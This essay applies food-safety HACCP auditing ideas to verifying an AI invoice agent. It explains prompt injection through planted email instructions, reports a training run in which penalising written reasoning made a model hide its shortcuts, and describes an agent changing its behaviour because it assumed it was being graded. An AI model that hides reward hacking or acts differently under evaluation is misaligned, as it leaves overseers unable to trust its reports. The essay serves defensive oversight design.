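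Variation in the agent's behavior weakens HACCP's assumption that the agent follows the diagram, but it does little to weaken an exact check that every payment must pass. It weakens checks more when a person or model judges the agent's work, because the evidence that the judge is reliable comes from the kinds of mistake the agent used to make.

### When someone changes the process

Under the Codex Alimentarius, businesses should review their controls periodically and after any significant change that could affect the hazards or the control measures, such as a new process, ingredient, product, piece of equipment or scientific finding. Changes to an AI agent can be harder to notice than a new oven in a factory. The agent's supplier can replace the model overnight without changing its name, and an engineer can change the agent's behaviour by editing one sentence of the prompt.

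A model that is better on average can be worse at particular tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks, running each version 20 times on each task. The average success rate rose in all five kinds of business, by 4 to 15 percentage points. But of the 507 tasks, the observed success rate rose on 291, stayed the same on 90 and fell on 126. Some of those falls must be due to chance. The changes were statistically significant on 164 tasks, counting both rises and falls. Still, a company that looked only at the averages would have approved the new version without finding out which tasks it did worse on.

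Sometimes an upgrade lowers even the average success rate. In Li and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 65% of the time, its successor GPT-5.6-sol 62%, and GPT-6 Astra 58%. On booking changes, the rate fell from 68% with GPT-5.4 to 56% with GPT-6 Astra. All the models had the same prompts, which may have suited the older one better, but a company that upgraded without rewriting its prompts could see a similar drop. Other upgrades improved results greatly. Claude Opus 5 succeeded about twice as often as Opus 4.6.

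*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares versions by the number of successes on each task. The company could run 300 saved invoices five times on the old version and five times on the new one. If both versions handle each invoice correctly 90% of the time, only one or two of the 300 would fall by chance from five successes to two or fewer. If 15 did, someone should find out what they have in common.

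No authority has set rules for when to revalidate an agent's checkpoints. The following triggers adapt the examples in Codex Alimentarius:

| Change | What the company should repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model in the agent | The saved invoices, the hazard worksheet, and seeded-fault tests wherever a person or model judges the agent's work |
| A new prompt | The saved invoices, and seeded-fault tests at the steps the prompt affects |
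| A new tool or wider permissions | The hazard analysis, including whether a payment can now bypass a checkpoint |
| A new model or prompt in a checker | All of that checker's seeded faults, with acceptable cases to measure false alarms |
| A new kind of input, such as invoices from another country | The worksheet, and saved examples of the new kind |
| News of a new type of fraud or attack | Seeded faults that imitate it |
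| A control chart signal with no known cause | The saved invoices, to find out whether the agent has changed |
| A year without any of these | The whole plan |

The repeated tests should come before the change goes live, unlike Williams' safety review at Geismar.

This could be a lot of work if the model changes every few months, so there is good reason to prefer checks that don't depend on the model. A program that compares account numbers works the same way for any agent, so its tests stay valid when the model changes. But a judge model's miss rate may change with the agent's model, even if nobody changes the judge, because the new agent may make mistakes the judge would also make. The company can also ask its supplier for a fixed model version, which lets it choose when to do the work.

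### Attackers who adapt

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The attack works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material as one body of text, and may treat part of the material as an instruction.

If a forged email gives the invoice agent a false fact, the harm still occurs roughly where the worksheet places it, at the change of bank account. But a planted instruction could make the agent do anything its tools allow, so permissions matter more than usual here. The hazard analysis should therefore cover, for every tool, what would happen if an outsider chose when and how to use it.

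A low miss rate is also less reassuring when someone is attacking the system. A heating step that kills 99.999% of bacteria is excellent because bacteria don't learn from one another how to survive it. But attackers can tailor their attempts to a particular defence, as Doshi and colleagues point out. In Trajectory Labs' tests, planted instructions succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude models without a checker. If attempts were independent, 770 of them would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success. An attacker who learned from each failure might need far fewer.

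The company has some advantages of its own. It might notice 770 hostile emails, and can block the sender after the first few.

Prompt injection strengthens the case for the fixed rules that Doshi and colleagues would enforce outside the agent. For the invoice agent, a program could refuse to put any account number from an email on the verified list until a clerk had confirmed it by phone. The email's arguments can't influence the program because it never reads them. The rule also keeps the agent from acting on a genuine email until someone makes the call.

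### Training that shapes an agent around a check

A check can also lose its value without an attacker. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, and a model sometimes earns the reward through a shortcut, such as passing a test without doing the task. Developers can often spot this in the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

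Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

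This was one small run and not part of any released model, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. In a similar Google run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

In HACCP terms, the training invalidated the measurement. The model's reasoning had provided some evidence about shortcuts, as temperature provides evidence about bacteria, until training rewarded the model for changing that reasoning. A similar problem occurred in food testing in 2008, when suppliers in China added the chemical melamine to watered-down milk. The usual test estimated protein from nitrogen, which melamine contains, so the milk passed and at least six infants died.

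A company that only rents a model can't make Google's mistake, but it could make a milder version of it. For example, an engineer might keep rewriting the invoice agent's prompt until a judge model stops flagging its emails. The emails may have become safer, or they may still have problems in wording that the judge misses. The company can tell which happened if it keeps a second set of tests that nobody uses for tuning.

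Agents may also respond to checks that don't exist. In a development run that Rupawalla describes, Gemini considered paying a customer a single $204 credit, then split it in two because it assumed that an evaluator wanted to see two deposits. The customer still got the right amount, but the run suggests that agents may behave differently when they think someone is grading them. This is another reason to make seeded faults look like ordinary work.

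### Food defence

The food industry uses a separate practice, food defence, to guard against deliberate contamination. HACCP suits this purpose badly because it depends on estimating how likely a hazard is, and nobody can estimate from past production how likely an employee is to poison a mixing tank next year. A US rule from 2016 instead requires many food companies to assess three things at each step: how many people an attack there could harm and how badly, how easily someone could get to the food, and how likely an attacker would be to succeed. They must also consider the possibility of an attacker who works at the plant.

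Applied to the invoice agent, these questions lead to some places that the hazard worksheet missed:

| Target | Who can reach it | What an attacker could gain | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | Anyone | Whatever the agent's tools allow | Fewer permissions, and rules outside the agent |
| The supplier record | The agent and several departments | Payments to a false account | A phone call before any new account takes effect |
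| The verified list | A few employees | The check at step 6 approves false accounts | Two people must approve each change |
| The program at step 6 | Engineers | No payment gets checked | A second person must approve any shutdown, and the log records it |

The last two rows are new. The HACCP study treated the verified list and the program as controls, but food defence treats them as targets.

I doubt that food defence would be a better model. Much of it relies on locks, badges and seals to keep people away from the food, but an invoice agent has to accept mail from strangers. An attacker can also send thousands of hostile emails from another country, whereas poisoning a tank means entering the plant and risking arrest. Deliberate attacks on food are rare, so companies have little evidence of which defences work. Fraud against accounts departments is common enough that the company can estimate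 its likelihood and test the phone calls with seeded forgeries, much as it would for an accidental error.

The company could keep a single worksheet and add two questions to each row: who could cause this on purpose, and would the control still work if that person knew about it? The phone call passes, because a criminal who knows that a clerk will call the number on file still has to get control of that number. Phoning only about invoices over €500 fails, because a criminal who knows the limit can send one for €40.

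## What audits and outbreaks show about HACCP

Food companies have decades of experience with verification, the part of HACCP that checks whether people follow the plan and whether it works. Some HACCP rules probably prevented illness, but several food plants caused large outbreaks after auditors had given them excellent marks.

### Who verifies, and with what evidence

Monitoring is, for example, reading the thermometer on a pasteuriser, while verification includes testing that thermometer against a more accurate one or searching last month's readings for gaps. Food Safety News' *An Epidemiological Model for HACCP Verification* (2015) gives the business the main responsibility for verification, through internal audits. Public health officials, consultants, customers and outside audit firms may also take part. Verifiers should check that science supports the controls and that the company's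 management can keep the hazards under control.

Much of the evidence comes from records. *Evaluation of the HACCP System in a University Canteen* (Osimani, Aquilanti and colleagues, 2013) describes an Italian canteen whose auditor looked for seven logs: corrective actions, hot food temperatures, cold food temperatures, cold rooms, raw materials, pest control and the origin of ingredients. The invoice agent's equivalents are its records of phone calls, seeded tests, program shutdowns and held payments.

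Audits and inspections overlap, but they differ in purpose and method. According to Powell, Erdozain and colleagues (2013) in *Audits and inspections are never enough*, an inspector measures or observes conditions, usually to enforce a law. An auditor assesses whether a company's procedures can control its risks and whether staff follow them, usually against a private standard. The table adds an equivalent of each kind of check for the invoice agent.

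| Kind of check | Who does it in the food industry | What they can do about a problem | Counterpart for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company's own staff | Change the process | The company's audit department tests the phone calls |
| Second-party audit | A customer that buys the food | Stop buying | The company examines the vendor that sells it the agent |
| Third-party audit | An outside firm, usually at the supplier's expense | Report the problem or give a poor rating | An outside firm certifies the vendor |
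| Inspection | A government agency | Use whatever powers the law provides | A regulator examines the company's payment controls |

Third-party auditors can't demand records, hold products or close a plant. Their standards are legally voluntary, but suppliers often have to meet them to sell to large retailers.

### Chicken after 1996

In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box spread a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. Four children died and 623 people fell ill, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Promise and Problems of HACCP* (2015). Three years later, the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) required meat and poultry plants to use HACCP.

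The rule that required HACCP also required written cleaning procedures, set limits for *Salmonella* and introduced government testing, as FSIS explained at the time. If illness fell afterwards, any of these measures could have been responsible.

In the best-known estimate of the rule's effect, Michael Williams and Eric Ebel of FSIS compared food-poisoning data from before and after the rule and estimated that it had prevented about 190,000 *Salmonella* illnesses from chicken (Food Safety News, *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken*, 2012). Food Safety News' later *25 years later FSIS final rule on pathogen reduction* says that chicken carcass contamination fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000, and that there were 190,000 fewer illnesses in 2000 than in 1995.

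Williams and Ebel worked for the agency that wrote the rule, and they had no comparison group of plants that the rule didn't cover. It is also uncertain how much contamination fell, because FSIS changed how it took samples, as the poultry trade site WATTAgNet points out.

Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009), in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, looked for an effect of HACCP on hospitalizations. They found 27,790 *Salmonella* cases among Americans aged 65 or over from 1991 to 2004, and compared the trends before and after 1997. Nationally, the rate fell at the same pace in both periods (p = 0.92). The trend improved significantly in the Pacific states. In one southern region, the rate fell before 1997 but not afterwards. The other seven regions showed no significant change.

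A simple comparison of hospital cases before and after 1997 would have credited HACCP with a decline that was already under way. But the study doesn't rule out an effect from HACCP. Chui and colleagues treated the rule as starting everywhere in the first week of 1997, although FSIS phased it in over several years, and their data include *Salmonella* from every source. The 190,000 illnesses were about 14% of an estimated 1.4 million *Salmonella* infections a year. A fall of that size, spread over several years, could be hard to see in these data. WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness?* reports a similar argument from FSIS, that a rise in illness from one food can hide a fall from another.

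*History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide* cites a much larger estimate, from the government, that HACCP had cut US foodborne illness by 20% by 2003. There were about 76 million foodborne illnesses a year around 2000, so a 20% cut would be roughly 15 million fewer illnesses a year, or 80 times the estimate for *Salmonella* in chicken. Other foods and microbes could account for some of the difference, but the 20% figure needs much stronger evidence than the chicken studies provide.

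### Why contamination fell again after 2006

In *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*, Ollinger and Bovay followed 185 chicken plants from 2000 to 2010. HACCP was mandatory throughout, but the results changed a lot.

| Period | What FSIS did | Share of chicken samples with *Salmonella* |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | Kept the 1996 limits, and proposed naming plants that failed but withdrew the idea | Rose from 9% to 14% |
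| 2006–2010 | Warned that it would name weaker plants, and did so from 2008 | Fell from 14% to 5% by 2010 |

The rise is less certain than the fall. Ollinger and Bovay also give 7% as the starting figure, and the average across plants stayed at about 12% from 2001 to 2006.

The 1996 limits gave plants little reason to improve. A plant passed if no more than 12 of 51 carcasses tested positive for *Salmonella*. FSIS chose this number so that a plant with the typical contamination rate before the rule, about 20%, would pass 80% of the time. A plant whose rate rose from 9% to 14% would still pass about 98% of the time, and a plant with 30% contamination would pass about one time in five. After three consecutive failures a plant faced tougher regulatory action, but it could keep producing. A court ruled in 2001 that FSIS couldn't shut a plant down for its *Salmonella* results alone.

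In 2006 FSIS began sorting plants into three grades. A plant earned the best grade if it had no more than half the permitted number of positive samples. FSIS warned that it would favour publishing test results unless 90% of plants reached that grade. Contamination fell at both good and bad plants after the warning, and the better plants improved further when FSIS began publishing names.

Ollinger and Bovay couldn't compare these plants with similar ones outside the policy, because FSIS inspects all but the smallest. FSIS also changed its testing and supervision at about the same time, so the threat of publicity may not be the only cause of the later improvement. But the introduction of HACCP can't be the cause, because it happened years earlier. A company could apply the same idea by reporting each team's seeded-fault results to senior managers, with a pass mark that gets stricter as the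 teams improve.

In *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry*, Williams, Ebel and colleagues (2020) reviewed more than 650,000 samples from 2000 to 2018. *Salmonella* became less common overall, though not steadily or in every product. This longer record is encouraging, but they could not identify the causes from the data.

### Juice and seafood

The strongest evidence that a HACCP rule prevented illness comes from juice. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, estimated that the US juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group under the rule. For example, if juice illnesses fell by 600 and would have fallen by 100 without the rule, judging by the comparison group, the estimate would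 be 500 illnesses prevented.

This is better than a before-and-after comparison, but it assumes that juice would otherwise have followed the same trend as the comparison group. Something else that affected only juice, such as a change in how people drink it, could still distort the result.

Juice also suits HACCP well, because processors have a heating step that kills the bacteria and can measure it. Plants that sell raw chicken can lower contamination, but most of the bacteria are killed later, when someone else cooks the meat. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* says that seafood HACCP failed for raw oysters because no step could remove the contamination, and that illnesses from oysters had nearly doubled by 2011. Its author opposes requiring HACCP everywhere, and the increase alone doesn't show what would have happened without the rule, but the explanation is consistent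 with HACCP's own principles.

For seafood in general, researchers have mostly measured whether companies follow the HACCP rule. *Was It Something I Ate?* (Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2005) analysed 14,255 inspection records from 4,443 US plants. Plants were more likely to meet cleaning standards when they faced a greater threat of inspection, but the threat had no statistically significant effect on HACCP compliance. Plants that complied with HACCP were also no more likely to meet the cleaning standards. The study cites government data showing that illness from microbes associated with seafood rose after 2000, while illness from those associated with meat, dairy and eggs fell.

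Poor inspections may be part of the reason. Alberini and colleagues describe a 2001 review by the General Accounting Office, which audits US government programmes. The review found that too many seafood inspections covered only paperwork because the plant wasn't making the relevant product that day. A checker who visits the accounts department when there are no new bank accounts to confirm would have the same problem.

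The FDA found more compliance in its own evaluation of US plants from 2006 to 2014, but there were still gaps. Inspectors judged that plants properly carried out the monitoring in their HACCP plans in 74% to 83% of cases, depending on the year. The number of inspections fell by 64% over the period, and the FDA prioritised riskier plants, so later results may look worse than the industry as a whole. The evaluation didn't measure illness, and counting completed checks doesn't show whether fewer people are getting sick.

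### Plants with excellent audits

In March 2008, an auditor from the firm AIB rated a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Georgia "superior". The plant had known when the auditor would arrive. Powell and colleagues report that the auditor was experienced in fresh produce but didn't know that peanuts could carry *Salmonella*. The company's own tests had been finding *Salmonella* in its products since June 2007.

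The outbreak that followed made 691 people ill in the United States and Canada, and nine died. More than 350 companies had sold products containing the peanuts, and the recall covered over 3,900 products. State inspectors had also found only minor problems at the plant, but some customers had identified problems in their own audits.

AIB also gave its "superior" rating to an Iowa egg producer. In 2010, *Salmonella* in the producer's eggs caused about 2,000 illnesses and led to the recall of 500 million eggs. AIB's audits covered more than 300 items, so a long checklist did not guarantee that auditors would find the hazard that mattered.

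AIB rated the plant that made the snack food Veggie Booty "excellent", but its audit didn't cover the plant's ingredient suppliers. In 2007 the snack caused a *Salmonella* outbreak. An audit of the invoice agent would have a similar gap if it left out the outside service that turns scanned invoices into text.

More recently, in July 2024, the US sliced-meat maker Boar's Head recalled liverwurst and other products from its plant in Jarratt, Virginia, because of *Listeria*, a bacterium that can grow in a refrigerator. Ten people died in the outbreak. In *Beyond the Score*, Muse, a food safety consultant with long experience as an auditor, lists Boar's Head among companies that had recent outbreaks, most of them despite acceptable or better audit scores. Muse also cites a file of noncompliance reports that federal inspectors wrote at the plant between August 2023 and August 2024. The inspectors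 had recorded problems but did not get them fixed in time to prevent the outbreak.

These cases don't show how often audits fail, because most food companies have audits and most pass. Suppose 950 of 1,000 plants pass, and a plant that failed is five times as likely to cause an outbreak in a given year (1% compared with 0.2%). On average, the plants that passed would still cause 1.9 outbreaks a year, and the plants that failed would cause 0.5. Nearly four-fifths of outbreaks would come from plants that passed, even though the audits helped predict which plants would cause outbreaks.

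A better test is to compare scores at places with and without outbreaks. Powell and colleagues describe a study of more than 160,000 restaurant inspections in Tennessee over seven years, which found no difference in scores between the two groups. A study in Miami-Dade County had a similar result. Both studies used government inspections of restaurants, not HACCP audits of factories. Many small outbreaks are also never traced to a restaurant, which would make a real difference harder to find. As of 2013, Powell and colleagues knew of no study comparing audit scores with outbreaks. They cite a ten-year study of US railways in which high audit scores went with somewhat better legal compliance but not necessarily with better safety.

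### Six reasons audits miss problems

Announcing audits in advance is the easiest weakness to fix. Peanut Corporation of America had time to prepare for its audits, and even an honest company may be tidier when it expects an auditor. In 2010, the meat company JBS installed cameras that outside auditors could watch at any hour. Compliance with its procedures reportedly rose above 99%, and staff improved within days, though there was no comparison group. An organisation running AI agents makes the same mistake as an announced audit when reviewers tell the team in advance which week of logs they will examine. The organisation already logs every tool call, so reviewers can choose the week afterwards.

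**Auditors paid by the company they audit** have a reason to be lenient, because a company that gets a bad result may hire someone else next time. It may also choose the cheapest quote, which usually pays for fewer hours. Muse says that auditors often face pressure to soften or remove findings, partly because a harsh report raises questions about earlier, more lenient ones. This is one auditor's account, and none of the outbreak cases proves that payment changed a rating. An organisation that checks its own agents creates a similar conflict of interest if the reviewer reports to a manager whose budget depends on the agent's success.

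**A checklist can leave out the relevant hazard.** Muse has seen sliced-meat plants whose monitoring plans never mention *Listeria*. Before cantaloupes caused a *Listeria* outbreak in 2011, research on the fruit had concentrated on *Salmonella*. Similarly, a reviewer might confirm that an AI agent has a named owner, a privacy policy and an approved model, but never ask whether a forged email could get the agent to change bank account details.

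A checklist can include the right question and still make the answer hard to find. Osimani and colleagues audited the university canteen twice a year without warning and also measured the temperature of its food.

| Year | Audit score out of 72 | Dishes outside the temperature limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 69 | 15% |
| 2009 | 67 | 28% |
| 2010 | 66 | 38% |
| 2011 | 68 | 42% |
| 2012 | 67 | 30% |

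The score hardly moved while the share of dishes outside the limits nearly tripled. Each audit had 36 questions worth one point each. The canteen failed the question about chilled cooked food, one of its critical control points, in eight of ten audits, but each failure lost only one point, the same as for an employee wearing earrings. The temperature samples were small, at 33 to 40 dishes a year, and tests found no *Salmonella*, *Listeria* or *E. coli*, but the score was still a poor guide to whether the canteen had its most important hazards under control. A company should report the result for each critical control point separately, so that a high total score doesn't hide a missed phone call.

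The canteen also shows that **records can look better than the work**. Its log of cold food temperatures was complete at every audit, although much of the cold food was too warm. Muse is suspicious of any plant that goes a year without recording a problem, because handwashing, water pressure and metal detectors all fail sometimes. In an agent workflow, the warning sign might be a perfect approval log in which a clerk approved each payment after two seconds.

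Weak prerequisite programmes, such as cleaning, can make a careful HACCP plan fail. In 2008, sliced meat from the Canadian company Maple Leaf Foods caused 57 *Listeria* illnesses and 22 deaths. The most likely source was the slicing machines. Staff had cleaned them as the manufacturer instructed, but meat residue remained deep inside. An organisation could make a similar mistake by giving its agent the permissions a vendor recommends without testing what the agent can reach.

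Maple Leaf is also an example of **results that nobody acts on**. The plant had satisfactory inspections and did more than 3,000 environmental tests a year, well beyond the legal requirement. Tests of the finished meat found nothing, but some tests of the plant found *Listeria* in the months before the outbreak. Staff dealt with each problem when they found it, but the company didn't recognise the pattern or find its cause. A team that checks an agent makes the same mistake when it closes each missed seeded fault as a separate ticket and never asks why faults keep getting through.

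The problem extends to people who commission audits. Powell and colleagues say that buyers often don't read the reports closely, and that neither the auditor nor the supplier has to tell a regulator about a serious failure. *An Evaluation of Food Safety Performance in Wineries* (López-Santiago, García García and Gómez-Villarino, 2022) found that corrective action and verification were the weakest parts of HACCP in practice at 21 wineries near Madrid. The wineries reported on themselves, and fewer than half of those invited replied, so actual performance could differ.

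### Is the method at fault, or its application?

Defenders of HACCP can argue that most of these companies didn't really use it. A company that ships peanuts after its own tests find *Salmonella* has skipped the corrective action that HACCP requires, and one that never identifies *Listeria* as a hazard has failed at HACCP's first principle, hazard analysis. The National Academies' *Scientific Criteria to Ensure Safe Food* calls HACCP the foundation of modern food safety assurance. Powell and colleagues, though critical of audits, put much of the blame on companies with a poor safety culture, and say that those who blame the auditor should blame themselves too.

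The defence that HACCP was applied badly is fair for Peanut Corporation of America, where a better list of critical control points would hardly have helped. But if defenders treat every outbreak as proof that someone applied HACCP badly, no outbreak can count against HACCP itself. The same problem arises when investigators diagnose "poor safety culture" only after people have fallen ill.

A method can also be sound in principle but too hard for most people to use. Medical researchers account for this by counting everyone assigned to a treatment, including those who stop taking it. The equivalent for HACCP is to compare all the plants required to use it, including those that used it badly, with similar plants that weren't required to. Regulators need this comparison because they can require a plan but can't make every company take it seriously. A company deciding whether to adopt HACCP would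 also want to know how well it works when people follow it.

Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish a bad method from bad application:

| Evidence | What would count against the method | What would count against its application |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of an outbreak | Staff followed the plan and met every limit, but people still fell ill | Staff skipped a control or ignored a missed limit |
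| Plants rated on how well they follow HACCP, before any outbreak | Careful plants have as many outbreaks as careless ones | Careful plants have fewer |
| The same plan under stronger incentives | Results stay the same | Results improve |
| Random assignment of HACCP or another method | HACCP does no better even where people follow it | HACCP does better only where people follow it |

None of these is perfect. The first depends on what investigators count as part of the method. Maple Leaf's staff followed the cleaning instructions, which points to a flaw in the plan. But the company also had test results that should have led it to change the plan, and using such results is part of HACCP. The second comparison could make HACCP look better than it is, because careful plants may also have newer equipment and better suppliers.

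The evidence from chicken plants fits the third row. Contamination fell from 14% to 5% while the basic HACCP requirement stayed the same, so many plants could evidently have done better earlier. This supports the defenders, although FSIS also changed its testing and supervision. It also suggests that requiring a HACCP plan may not be enough.

FSIS could have run something close to the fourth comparison, but it phased in the rule by plant size. If it had chosen at random which plants of each size went first, researchers could have compared them with those still waiting.

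A company with agents can do this easily. It could randomly assign half of its suppliers to checkpoints chosen with HACCP and half to the simpler approval rules, while keeping the phone call about new accounts for all of them. It would then seed the same faults in both halves and count how many got through, how many good payments each system stopped, and how many hours each took. The company should also record whether staff carried out each check, because the plan needs to change if a fault gets past a check that was done properly, but if the clerk skipped the check, the company needs to find out why before it blames the plan.
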